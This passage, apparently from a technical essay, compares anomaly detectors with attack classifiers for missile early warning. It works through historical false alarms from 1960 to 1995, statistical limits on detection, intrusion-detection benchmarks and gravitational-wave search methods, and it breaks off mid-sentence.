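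The attack classifier's score would have depended on which non-attack examples it was trained on. Engineers could easily have simulated the Moon, since astronomers can predict its position centuries ahead. But the Air Force's 1957 requirement was only that the system reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, and Wright says that nobody considered the Moon during the design. The designers would probably have left it out of the training set too.

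Without the Moon among its examples, the classifier would have had to rely on whatever features it had. A strong echo from the direction of the Soviet Union looks like an attack. The timing does not. Ray reports that the Moon reached the upper beam 20 minutes after the lower one, whereas a missile 2,000 miles away and climbing at 3 kilometres a second would take about a minute. (A 1975 study for the Pentagon, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, mentions echoes in only one of the beams. That would have been even less like a missile.)

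The station soon had other false alarms. Maintenance signal generators and vehicles near the antennas caused electrical interference, which appeared in one beam at a time. Then satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms in both beams, until engineers installed a modification in July 1961. An anomaly detector would probably have flagged each kind of signal when it first appeared. A classifier would have done better with the interference, because every simulated missile crosses both beams, but it would have needed examples of satellites, which also cross both.

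### Sunlight over Montana, 1983

The Soviet Union tried to avoid sun glints by watching American missile fields from the side. From high above northern Europe, an Oko satellite saw the fields at the edge of the Earth, where a climbing missile would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds had to cross a long stretch of absorbing air to reach the satellite.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) calculates that the satellite, the Malmstrom missile field in Montana and the Sun were in line at that moment. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight to the satellite, one after another. This is a reconstruction, but it is consistent with *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*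 (Podvig, 2002), which attributes the false alarm to software that could not handle reflections of the Sun.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, in command of the bunker, did not endorse the warning. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as later saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

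An anomaly detector would probably have flagged the glints. The system had gone on combat duty only in 1982, and Forden thinks this may have been the first time since then that the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields had lined up this way. A detector that looked at launch patterns would have given an even higher anomaly score. The United States tests its land-based missiles from California, so five apparent launches from silos in Montana were unlike anything in the recordings.

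Petrov compared the report of five launches with what he would expect in an attack as well as in peacetime. In terms of the likelihood ratio, he judged that $p(\text{five launches}\mid\text{attack})$ was very small. An anomaly detector does not estimate this probability, so it cannot make the same comparison.

A classifier can treat a small number of missiles as evidence of a false alarm, as Petrov did, if its simulations support that conclusion. Podvig writes that the main requirement for the Soviet system was to detect a large-scale attack, not isolated launches, so a Soviet training set would probably have consisted mostly of large attacks. Either the number of missiles or their launch site would then have been enough to separate the classes perfectly, because the simulated attacks would have had hundreds of missiles rising from silo fields, while the peacetime launches would have come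 one or a few at a time from test sites. The five missiles reported from Montana resembled peacetime launches in number but an attack in location. The training data would not have determined which feature the classifier relied on, so it might have classified the warning as peacetime activity or as an attack. Testing it on more simulated attacks of the same kind would not have revealed which.

Petrov's argument also worked only because the error was small. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack this year at 1 per cent, and thinks that 1 per cent of attacks would begin with about five missiles and the rest with hundreds. The officer also thinks that the new satellites have a 2 per cent chance this year of falsely reporting five launches, and a 0.1 per cent chance of falsely reporting hundreds. All these figures are invented. They give

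$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{five})}{P(\text{no attack}\mid\text{five})}\approx\frac{0.01\times0.01}{0.02}=0.005$$

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{hundreds})}{P(\text{no attack}\mid\text{hundreds})}\approx\frac{0.01\times0.99}{0.001}=9.9$$

After a report of five missiles, the officer should put the probability of an attack at about 0.5 per cent. After a report of hundreds, the same reasoning gives 91 per cent, even if the report is false. Forden similarly argues, without numbers, that if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake.

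The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle, so that the Sun could not blind both views at once. Engineers also changed the software to filter out such reflections. According to Forden and colleagues, Russia had more than 15 years of data on such natural effects by 2000. An anomaly detector trained on that data would be much less likely to flag the glint.

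### A research rocket from Norway, 1995

The warning of 25 January 1995 began with the correct detection of a four-stage rocket, a Black Brant XII, which American and Norwegian scientists had launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Scientists often launched rockets from there, but this one had an unusual configuration.

Forden and colleagues argue that the rocket looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, to Russia's low-resolution radars. The first two stages fell away too low for the radars to detect. The burnt-out third stage then coasted into view behind the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident burning its second stage, and the rocket shed its nose cone at about the moment a Trident would.

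The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the route that missiles from the main American silo fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Russia has never released official details, so some of this account is inference.

Both methods would have been right to treat the object as a rocket. An anomaly detector with the launch site in its training data would probably still have scored the flight fairly high, because the flight was unlike those in the data.

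An attack classifier would probably have scored the Black Brant high too, if its simulated attacks included a Trident fired to blind the radars. Adding research rockets to the non-attack examples would have helped only a limited amount, because the classifier must give the same score to a Trident and a Black Brant that produce the same radar readings.

Evidence from Russian satellites settled the matter. They were monitoring the American silo fields and showed that no missiles had left them, which made little sense if the rocket was the start of a large attack. A classifier that used launch patterns could have drawn on the same evidence, lowering its score as the minutes passed without further launches. But this takes time, and Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about 10 minutes before ending the alert. Forden and colleagues estimate that submarine missiles from the Atlantic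 could have destroyed Moscow less than 10 minutes after the radars first detected them, and the satellites over the silo fields could not rule out such an attack.

Forden mentions a launch notification that went out before the flight. If the radar crews had been using a simple list of announced launches, they would have learned more from it than from either score.

### An exercise on live screens, 1979

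In 1979 and 1980, warning displays showed attacks that the sensors had not detected. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a reserve command post in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. At least 10 fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

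Early reports blamed the false warning on someone loading a training tape. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says that data from a test scenario accidentally entered the live warning computers. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and its output somehow reached the regular displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

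Within minutes, officers looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations. Neither showed any missiles, so they cancelled the alert.

A classifier given the same data as the screens would almost certainly have reported an attack, because people write both exercise scenarios and classifier training scenarios to look like attacks, perhaps with the same software. If the classifier had learned to treat its simulator's quirks as signs of an attack, an exercise made with that simulator might even have scored higher than a real attack.

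An anomaly detector in the same place would also have raised an alarm, since no peacetime recording contains 1,400 missiles. But if engineers had mistakenly left earlier exercises in the training data, the detector might not have raised an alarm that morning, and perhaps not during a real attack either.

Petrov's reasoning would not have helped, because the screens showed a recognisable pattern of attack, according to Forden, and 1,400 missiles would have been enough to start a war. Either detector would have correctly raised no alarm if it had been reading raw sensor data, because those data contained nothing to score.

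In response, NORAD built a separate test facility for $16 million. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not happen again, since engineers no longer test software on the live system.

### A 46-cent chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later, it showed more. Officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

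This may have been the night Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a 3 a.m. call reporting 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to November 1979, but Daryl Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better.

The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD constantly transmitted a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater explain that a faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile counts reappeared. The suspected chip, which cost 46 cents, did not fail again in later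 tests, but investigators concluded that it was the cause.

An anomaly detector applied to these messages would have raised an alarm at once. If every message in the archive had zeros in those fields, their standard deviation was zero, so any other number would be infinitely many standard deviations from the mean, and the detector would have responded as strongly to 2 missiles as to 200.

A classifier that scored one message at a time would probably have classified 200 missiles as an attack, while one that scored the whole sequence would have had more evidence of an error. Forden describes displays that went from two missiles to none and then to 200, which would not happen in a simulated attack. A simulated attack would also look the same at every command post, but these screens disagreed. The officers on duty noticed both problems and saw that the sensors had detected nothing, and within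 minutes they all judged the data to be false.

But erratic data do not rule out an attack. Hart and Goldwater ask whether the same officers could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. A classifier would have the same weakness if its builders had simulated attacks only with perfectly working equipment.

Engineers also could not have found many examples of such faults to train on. NORAD's spokesmen thought that a computer or communications device sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980.

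Afterwards, NORAD stopped using attack reports as line checks and added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with data straight from the sensors under most conditions. That comparison needs no machine learning and would have exposed the errors of both 1979 and 1980. The political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that it could still mislead if a real launch happened at the same time as a false report. The Soviet exercise of March 1980 put four real missiles in the air, and the projected path of one appeared to reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have seemed to confirm the false report.

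A detector that read raw sensor data would correctly have raised no alarm on 3 June. But its score would also have to reach the officer through computers and communication lines, where a faulty chip like NORAD's could change it too.

The scores in the table are reasoning, and they assume that each detector read the data in which the error appeared.

| Case | Probable anomaly score | Probable classifier score | Evidence that resolved it |
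|---|---|---|---|
| Moonrise at Thule, 1960 | High until the archive included moonrises | Low if the Moon was among the non-attack examples, otherwise uncertain | The computer predicted no points of impact |
| Exercise data at NORAD, 1979 | High | Very high | Raw satellite data and radars showed no missiles |
| Faulty chip at NORAD, 1980 | Very high | High for single messages, lower for the sequence | Sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and the screens disagreed |
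| Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | High | High if it relied on launch site, low if it relied on number | Petrov judged that five missiles were too few |
| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | Fairly high | High at first, lower as no other launches followed | Satellites showed no launches from American silos, and Russia tracked the rocket for about 10 minutes |

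## How each method handles attack types it was not trained on

The five historical warnings were all false, but a detector can also miss a real attack, most easily one of a type that nobody simulated. Because an anomaly detector doesn't learn from a list of attack types, it may handle a new type better than a classifier. Whether it does depends on how far the attack departs from peacetime activity and on how many features the detector uses.

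### A new attack on two features

Suppose a detector uses two features, the number of missiles in the air and the distance of their launch sites from the usual ones. After rescaling, the peacetime values of these features follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulated attacks are large salvos from familiar sites, with a mean of 4 for number and 0 for distance. The real attack is a few missiles from an unfamiliar site, with a mean of 0 for number and 4 for distance. Both kinds of attack have the same spread as the peacetime data. This example is invented, but simple enough to calculate exactly.

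An ideal classifier trained on these data learns the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{simulated attack})}{p(x\mid\text{peacetime})}=4x_1-8$$

The classifier learns to ignore the distance of the launch sites, $x_2$, because it varies in the same way in the simulated attacks as in peacetime. For one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the threshold on $x_1$ has to be 3.09. Simulated attacks average 4 on this feature and exceed the threshold 82 per cent of the time. The real attack averages 0, as peacetime activity does, so it exceeds the threshold 0.1 per cent of the time, which is the same as the false-alarm rate.

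The anomaly detector's score is the squared distance from the centre of the peacetime data, $x_1^2+x_2^2$. In peacetime, the chance that this score exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so the threshold for the same false-alarm rate is $2\ln 1000$, or 13.8, and the boundary is a circle with a radius of 3.72. Both attack types are centred slightly outside the circle, at a distance of 4 from the peacetime centre, and the detector catches 66 per cent of each type.

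The anomaly detector catches fewer of the simulated attacks than the classifier because some of its permitted false alarms come from directions where no simulated attack lies. To stay within the false-alarm limit, its boundary has to be at 3.72, compared with 3.09 for the classifier.

An attacker who knows which detector is in use can exploit these differences. Against the classifier, the attacker can move any distance along the second feature without raising the detection rate. Against the anomaly detector, an attack centred more than about 3.6 from the middle, in any direction, is more likely than not to raise an alarm. The chance falls to 6 per cent for an attack centred 2 from the middle and 0.7 per cent for one centred 1 from it. To avoid detection, the attacker therefore has to stay close to routine activity, which may rule out a large attack but not a small one.

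One false alarm per 1,000 observations is far too many for missile warning. With thresholds set for one false alarm per 8 million observations, or about one in 1,000 years, the classifier detects 12 per cent of the simulated attacks and the anomaly detector 6 per cent. These figures are low partly because of the choice of four standard deviations; two hundred missiles rising from silo fields would be much further from anything in the archive.

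### Uninformative features

Adding 98 features that vary in the same way in peacetime and during an attack, such as the time of day or the cloud cover over distant oceans, lowers the anomaly detector's detection rate from 66 to about 3 per cent at one false alarm per 1,000 observations.

On average, each feature adds 1 to the squared distance of a peacetime observation, with a variance of 2. With two features, the squared distance averages 2, with a standard deviation of 2. The attack adds 16 to the average, which is eight standard deviations. With 100 features, the squared distance averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the same 16 is just over one standard deviation. The threshold has risen to 149, which is above the attack's average of 116.

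The attack would have to be centred about 7.7 from the middle, instead of 4, for the detection rate to return to 66 per cent. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, derives the general rule for tests that, like this detector, perform as well as possible in their worst direction. The distance needed for a given detection rate grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, so sixteen times as many features roughly double it.

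The classifier avoids this problem if it has enough training examples, because it learns that the 98 features are the same in both classes and ignores them. It still detects 82 per cent of the simulated attacks but only 0.1 per cent of the real ones, because it treats the distance of the launch sites as uninformative too.

### Several guesses at once

The builders of a classifier could simulate more types of attack. If they include both types in the example, they could use a simple rule that raises an alarm when either feature is high. To keep the total at one false alarm per 1,000 observations, they must limit each feature to half of the false alarms, which raises each threshold from 3.09 to 3.29. The rule then detects 76 per cent of attacks of either type.

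The builders could even guess that an attack might raise any one of the 100 features and allot each feature a hundredth of the allowed false alarms. The threshold for every feature would then be 4.26.

| Rule, at one false alarm per 1,000 observations | Simulated attack | Real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on one attack type | 82% | 0.1% |
| Alarm if either of two features is high | 76% | 76% |
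| Anomaly detector with two features | 66% | 66% |
| Alarm if any of 100 features is high | 40% | 40% |
| Anomaly detector with 100 features | 3% | 3% |

The rule does much better than the anomaly detector with the same features, even though 98 of its hundred guesses about which feature an attack raises are wrong. It works because the guesses all correctly assume that an attack raises one feature a great deal. If an attack instead raised all 100 features by 0.4 each, its centre would still be 4 from the middle, so the anomaly detector would again catch about 3 per cent of such attacks, but the rule would catch less than 1 per cent.

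### The limits of general tests

Statisticians have long studied the same trade-off in goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether data could have come from a stated distribution. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that every such test detects small departures well in only a limited number of directions. Let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate, and let $g_i$ be the largest gap between the test's detection rate and $\alpha$ for departures of up to $K$ standard deviations in direction $i$. If the directions are at right angles to one another, then

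$$\sum_i g_i^2\le\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right)$$

With one false alarm per 1,000 observations and departures of up to two standard deviations, the right-hand side is 0.054. Each direction with a gap of 10 percentage points uses up 0.01 of that, so no test can have a gap that large in more than five directions, even with thousands of features. A test designed for a single direction detects 14 per cent of departures of two standard deviations in that direction.

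The limit is strict for faint attacks but loosens as they get stronger. At four standard deviations, it would allow a gap of 50 percentage points in about 35,000 directions, so it doesn't explain why the 100-feature anomaly detector falls to 3 per cent. The detector falls that low because it guards against every possible combination of features, most of which no attack would produce.

More data doesn't remove the restriction either. With more observations, a test can detect smaller departures, but Janssen shows that the same limit applies once the departures are rescaled to match. Even well-known general tests detect some kinds of departure better than others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of observations below each value with the expected share, is most sensitive to a shift in the median. On the brightness of infrared events, it would best detect a change in the typical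 event, but a missile attack might change only the brightest few.

Janssen advises finding out which departures a test detects well and choosing a test with the likely departures in mind. Engineers working on missile warning therefore have to think about possible attacks even if they choose anomaly detection.

### Anomaly detection as classification

Describing anomaly detection as a form of classification makes its assumption about attacks explicit. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) starts from a reference distribution $\mu$ that the engineer chooses. Let $h(x)$ be the density of normal data relative to $\mu$, so $h(x)=2$ means observations like $x$ are twice as common in normal data as in the reference. An observation counts as an anomaly if $h(x)$ is at or below a chosen level $\rho$.

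To build such a detector, engineers draw artificial examples from $\mu$, label them as anomalies and train an ordinary classifier to separate them from the real normal data. If they give the artificial examples $\rho$ times the total weight of the real ones, an ideal classifier learns

$$P(\text{normal}\mid x)=\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\rho}$$

This is above one half exactly when $h(x)$ is above $\rho$, so the classifier draws the same boundary as the anomaly detector.

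Engineers had long added artificial anomalies as a rule of thumb. Steinwart and colleagues show that the practice is sound if the artificial examples come from a suitable distribution and the classifier gives them the right weight. They also note that many popular methods, including mixtures of Gaussians, implicitly use a uniform reference distribution, under which an attack is equally likely anywhere in the range of the features.

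In the two-feature example, engineers get the anomaly detector's circle if they use a uniform reference, and the classifier's straight line if they use the simulated attacks as the reference. A density score can change when engineers switch from brightness to its logarithm because a reference that is uniform on one scale isn't uniform on the other.

Both methods rely on assumptions about what an attack would look like. Those behind the attack classifier are detailed and may be badly wrong. The anomaly detector relies on vaguer assumptions, so it raises false alarms on observations that no attack would produce. Engineers can also choose assumptions between these extremes. They can, for example, generate artificial launch patterns with any number of missiles from any place where a submarine or launcher could be, leaving out physically impossible patterns.

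Steinwart and colleagues tested their approach on 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer, divided into 11,664 one-hour windows with 12 features each. They had no labelled intrusions, so they measured how often each detector raised an alarm on normal traffic and how much of the feature space it treated as normal. Their classifier and a mixture of Gaussians did best, ahead of a single Gaussian and a one-class SVM. But they warn that a detector can do very well on these measures and still be poor at finding intrusions if the intrusions don't follow the chosen reference distribution.

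### Labelled anomalies that help and hurt

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) show in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* that adding a few examples of attacks to an anomaly detector's training data can make the detector worse at finding other anomalies.

In one experiment, they used small greyscale pictures of clothing, with tops as the normal class. They trained Deep SVDD, which pulls normal examples towards a fixed centre, on 6,000 pictures of tops. They then trained Deep SAD, a version that also pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre, on the same tops and 600 pictures of one other item. Both detectors had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The detection rates are averages over 100 runs:

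| Item to detect | Trained on tops only | Shirts as labelled anomalies | Sneakers as labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% |

Training on labelled shirts helped the detector find shirts, pullovers and coats, but its detection rate for boots fell from 92 to 29 per cent. Training on labelled sneakers improved detection of footwear and bags, with almost no loss for other items. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the labelled anomalies resemble the normal data. Shirts look like tops, the normal data here, so the model has to change its scores a lot to separate them, and the change affects other items unevenly.

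The same pattern appeared in radio measurements of a mobile network. A detector trained only on normal use caught 99 per cent of wideband attacks, which disrupt a wide range of frequencies, but almost no narrowband ones. Given labelled examples of one narrowband attack, it caught more than 90 per cent of both narrowband types, but its detection rates for the two wideband types fell to 38 and 50 per cent. Given labelled wideband examples instead, it caught practically all wideband attacks but still missed nearly all narrowband ones.

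Training on a mixture of anomalies only partly solved the problem. When the labelled anomalies were shirts and sneakers in equal shares, the detector again found 95 per cent of boots but only 5 per cent of trousers.

The obvious use of simulation in missile warning is to train a detector on difficult cases, such as an attack that looks like a test launch. These cases correspond to the shirts in the clothing data. If the pattern in the clothing and radio signal results carries over, a detector trained on difficult attacks would get better at finding them but might get worse at finding attacks it used to detect easily. Engineers can check for this by testing the detector on obvious attacks, such as large salvos, before and after adding the difficult ones to its training data.

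### How many examples are enough

In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) asked how many examples of a fault engineers need before those examples are worth using. They generated artificial data in which healthy products formed three clusters and faulty ones lay on a noisy sphere. They compared 14 detectors on data with 2 or 10 features, using 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, of which as few as 5 were faulty. Because they had defined the distributions, they could also calculate the best possible result.

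Simple detectors trained only on healthy data did best when there were fewer than about 20 faulty examples. These detectors score an observation by its distance from its nearest neighbours or by how sparse the data around it are. With 30 to 50 faulty examples, methods that learned from the faults did as well or better. Ordinary classifiers did best with 2 features, and methods that combine labels with anomaly detection did best with 10. More healthy examples made little difference.

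Classifiers also performed erratically when the data contained very few faults. With 10 features and 5 faulty examples among 1,000, a support vector machine had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.92 in 95 per cent of the runs. A nearest-neighbour detector's AUC stayed between 0.95 and 0.98.

In this study, the faults in the training and test data came from the same distribution, so the result applies to 50 real examples. A simulator can easily produce 50 attacks or 50 million, but if the simulation is wrong, no number of them is equivalent to 50 real ones.

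Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, reached a similar conclusion from a larger study of 98,436 experiments, with 30 algorithms on 57 datasets in fields from medicine to finance. None of the 14 methods that used no labels was statistically better than all the others. When 1 per cent of the anomalies in the training data had labels, most methods designed for partial labels beat the best of those 14. Most ordinary classifiers needed labels on about 10 per cent to do the same. Wheat and colleagues point out that 1 per cent is a different number of examples in each dataset, and that the number matters more than the percentage.

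Han and colleagues also tested how the kind of anomaly affects the result. They fitted a model to normal data and used it to generate four kinds of artificial anomaly:

| Kind of anomaly | How it differs from normal data | Possible equivalent in missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Lies slightly outside a normal cluster | A missile test with a slightly unusual path |
| Global | Can lie anywhere in the feature space | A sensor fault that scatters its readings |
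| Dependency | Breaks the usual relationship between features | A long burn with a low final speed |
| Clustered | Resembles the other anomalies | Attacks that all follow one plan |

For local, global and dependency anomalies, the best method that used no labels beat most of the methods that did. For local anomalies, this was true even when half the training anomalies were labeled. A few labeled examples can't represent anomalies that differ from normal data in many ways, and training on them may bias the model towards anomalies like those examples. Labels clearly helped only with clustered anomalies, because a few examples of these resemble the rest.

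The case for an attack classifier is therefore strongest if attacks closely resemble one another. Rocket plumes may meet this condition because they have much in common, but an adversary can choose a launch pattern that the defenders have not imagined.

No single method did well on all four kinds of anomaly. The method that was best at finding local anomalies did poorly on clustered ones. An engineer therefore needs to know what kind of anomaly to expect in order to choose the best detector, as Janssen's theorem also suggests.

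Experiments with irrelevant features showed the same effect as the 100-feature calculation, but it was smaller. When Han and colleagues added half as many random features as there were original ones, the performance of classifiers trained with full labels fell by at most 5 per cent, while that of methods with some or no labels fell by up to 10 per cent.

### Attacks held out of training

The experiments by Wheat et al. and Han et al. used the same kinds of anomalies for training and testing. Researchers can test a detector on an unseen type of attack by removing all examples of that type from the training data, retraining the detector and checking whether it catches them. Most such tests come from computer security, where real or staged attacks are plentiful.

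In 1998, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a blind test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, using both attack types from the training data and new ones. The best systems detected most of the old attacks but missed roughly half of the new ones in two important categories, break-ins from outside and attacks that disable a service. A second test in 1999 also included both old and new attacks.

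Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran a newer test on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a collection of network traffic from five days with staged attacks. Each observation was one connection between two computers, described by 82 features. Zaro trained four classifiers on normal traffic and five families of attack, then tested them on a sixth. Two anomaly detectors trained only on normal traffic. All had a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent of normal connections, and the detection rates are averages over five runs:

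| Held-out attack | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest (anomaly detector) | Autoencoder (anomaly detector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood from one source | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Flood from many sources | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
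| Average of all six families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

(The average includes two families with too few examples to judge separately.)

All four classifiers detected at least 99.9 per cent of attacks from families in their training data, but performed much worse on unfamiliar ones. Even on those, they did better on average than the anomaly detectors, for which every attack was new. One likely reason is that some held-out attacks resembled others in the training data. For example, every classifier caught floods from many sources, and Zaro suggests this is because the training data still included floods from a single source.

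The anomaly detectors missed most attacks because normal traffic contains many odd but harmless connections, and an attack raised an alarm only if it was stranger than 99 per cent of normal traffic. The detectors' AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90 don't show this weakness because AUC is calculated across all alarm thresholds. The large number of features may also have hurt detection. In addition, a flood is abnormal as a group of connections, but these detectors scored connections one at a time.

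The random forest's detection rate for unseen port scans varied widely with the random choice of training examples. It caught between 81 and 85 per cent of the scans in two runs and between 23 and 26 per cent in the other three. Engineers who trained it only once would not have known whether their model would catch most of these scans or miss most of them.

In a second collection of traffic, the random forest detected 83 per cent of unseen attacks on average, XGBoost 71 per cent and the convolutional network 29 per cent. The choice of classifier mattered in both collections, but the size of the differences depended on the data.

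Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* that anomaly detectors are unsuitable for practical use because they also flag new kinds of harmless traffic, which raises their false-alarm rates. When the false-alarm rate is held fixed, as in Zaro's test, the same weakness appears as a low detection rate.

*Zero Day Attacks* (2026) questions whether researchers are testing the right thing, because many assume that an attack on a previously unknown flaw will produce unusual behaviour. The traffic that exploits a new flaw can look ordinary, and an anomaly detector would then have nothing to flag. In missile warning, too, a new weapon can produce familiar sensor data.

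### New weapons in pixels and tracks

None of these experiments used missile-warning data, so what follows is inferred from them and from the physics of rockets.

A new missile is least likely to cause trouble at the pixel level, because its plume still stands out from the ground in the same infrared band. For a classifier trained on recorded plumes, it would probably be like the second kind of flood in Zaro's test, a new type closely related to one in the training data. An anomaly detector could probably flag it too.

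Both methods would have more difficulty detecting a missile with an unusually dim plume, because its pixels would look more like background. Engineers could simulate dim plumes and add them to the training data. But these plumes are close to normal data, and the clothing experiment suggests that training on them could unpredictably change the scores of other unusual plumes. Engineers have recordings of many real plumes, so they can measure such changes by testing on them, which they can't do for launch patterns.

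Hypersonic gliders are an obvious example of an unseen track type. A rocket launches the glider, so its track looks familiar for the first few minutes. An anomaly detector would probably give the glider's later manoeuvres a high anomaly score if a sensor could follow them. But a classifier trained to separate ballistic missiles from false tracks might have learned to associate missiles with smooth, predictable paths, and might label a manoeuvring object as a false track.

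Engineers can test track classifiers in the same way as intrusion detectors. The archive contains launches of many types of missile, so they can remove every launch of one type, retrain the classifier and count how many of those launches it misses. They should repeat the training several times with different random samples, since a single run could be misleading. The results would show how well the classifier detects an unfamiliar missile that resembles past ones, but would be less informative about a weapon that flies in a completely different way.

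### Launch patterns that look routine

Engineers can test a classifier on unfamiliar launch patterns by holding out some simulated scenarios. For example, they could train it without any submarine attacks and then test it on those. The test is worth running because a classifier that fails it will probably fail on some real attacks too. Passing is weaker evidence that the classifier will detect real attacks, because the same people wrote all the scenarios, perhaps with shared assumptions about how a war would start, and a real attack could differ from every one of them.

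An anomaly detector should easily detect a massive attack, even one from an unexpected direction, as long as the number of missiles is one of its features. It would be less reliable for a single missile from a submarine. The launch site might be unusual, but so are the sites of some tests, and the detector's threshold has to be above the strangest harmless launches in the archive. Adding more features wouldn't necessarily help. If the features also include the weather, the day of the week and the condition of every sensor, many ordinary launches will be unusual in some way, and one missile from a strange place will stand out less.

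Attackers can also imitate routine activity on purpose. They could launch during an announced exercise, from a site they often use and in a direction they have used before. If the sensor data during the first minutes are exactly like those of a test, then

$$p(x\mid\text{attack})=p(x\mid\text{peacetime})$$

and any detector that uses only those data raises an alarm for the attack as often as it does for a test. This applies equally to a classifier, even if its training data include a perfect simulation of the attack. As the missiles move away from the usual test path, their tracks provide new evidence, but the warning officer has lost time.

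An anomaly detector could miss an orbital weapon launched like a satellite until its braking burn, because the launch would look routine and get a low anomaly score. A classifier could recognise the combination of a launch and a later braking burn if its builders had simulated it. An anomaly detector could flag the burn without any simulation, but only if its features included engine burns by objects already in orbit, and engineers who had never considered such an attack might have left those burns out.

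## Physics and astronomy searches that use both methods

Missile-warning engineers cannot measure how many real attacks their detectors would miss. Physicists searching for gravitational waves once had a similar problem. They had plenty of real background noise but only calculated examples of the signal, because no detector had ever registered one. They built one kind of search that relied on the calculations and another that hardly used them, and were able to test both on a real signal in 2015. Particle physicists also combine real background data with simulated signals as they continue to look for particles that nobody has recorded.

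### Searching with and without a waveform

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that spread out from events such as the merger of two black holes. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, one in Washington State and one in Louisiana. Each detector has two 4-kilometre arms, and a passing wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other. The wave takes at most about 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites.

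Physicists can calculate the wave from two merging black holes using general relativity. In matched filtering, they compare the data with a large set of calculated waveforms, called templates:

$$\langle h,d\rangle=4\,\mathrm{Re}\int\frac{\tilde h^{*}(f)\,\tilde d(f)}{S_n(f)}\,df$$

Here $\tilde d(f)$ is the data at frequency $f$, $\tilde h(f)$ the template and $S_n(f)$ the usual noise power. The result is large when the data rise and fall in step with the template, and frequencies where the detector is noisy count for less. If the noise were Gaussian, the result would rank data in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no search for a wave of known shape could do better. Matched filtering corresponds to an attack classifier, but its templates come from a well-tested theory.

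Real noise also contains glitches, which are brief disturbances in one detector. A loud glitch can score highly against a template that it barely resembles. Abbott (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, describes how the software guards against this. It checks several frequency bands separately and calculates a number, $\chi_r^2$, that is close to 1 if they all fit the template. When $\chi_r^2$ is above 1, the software reduces the signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$ to

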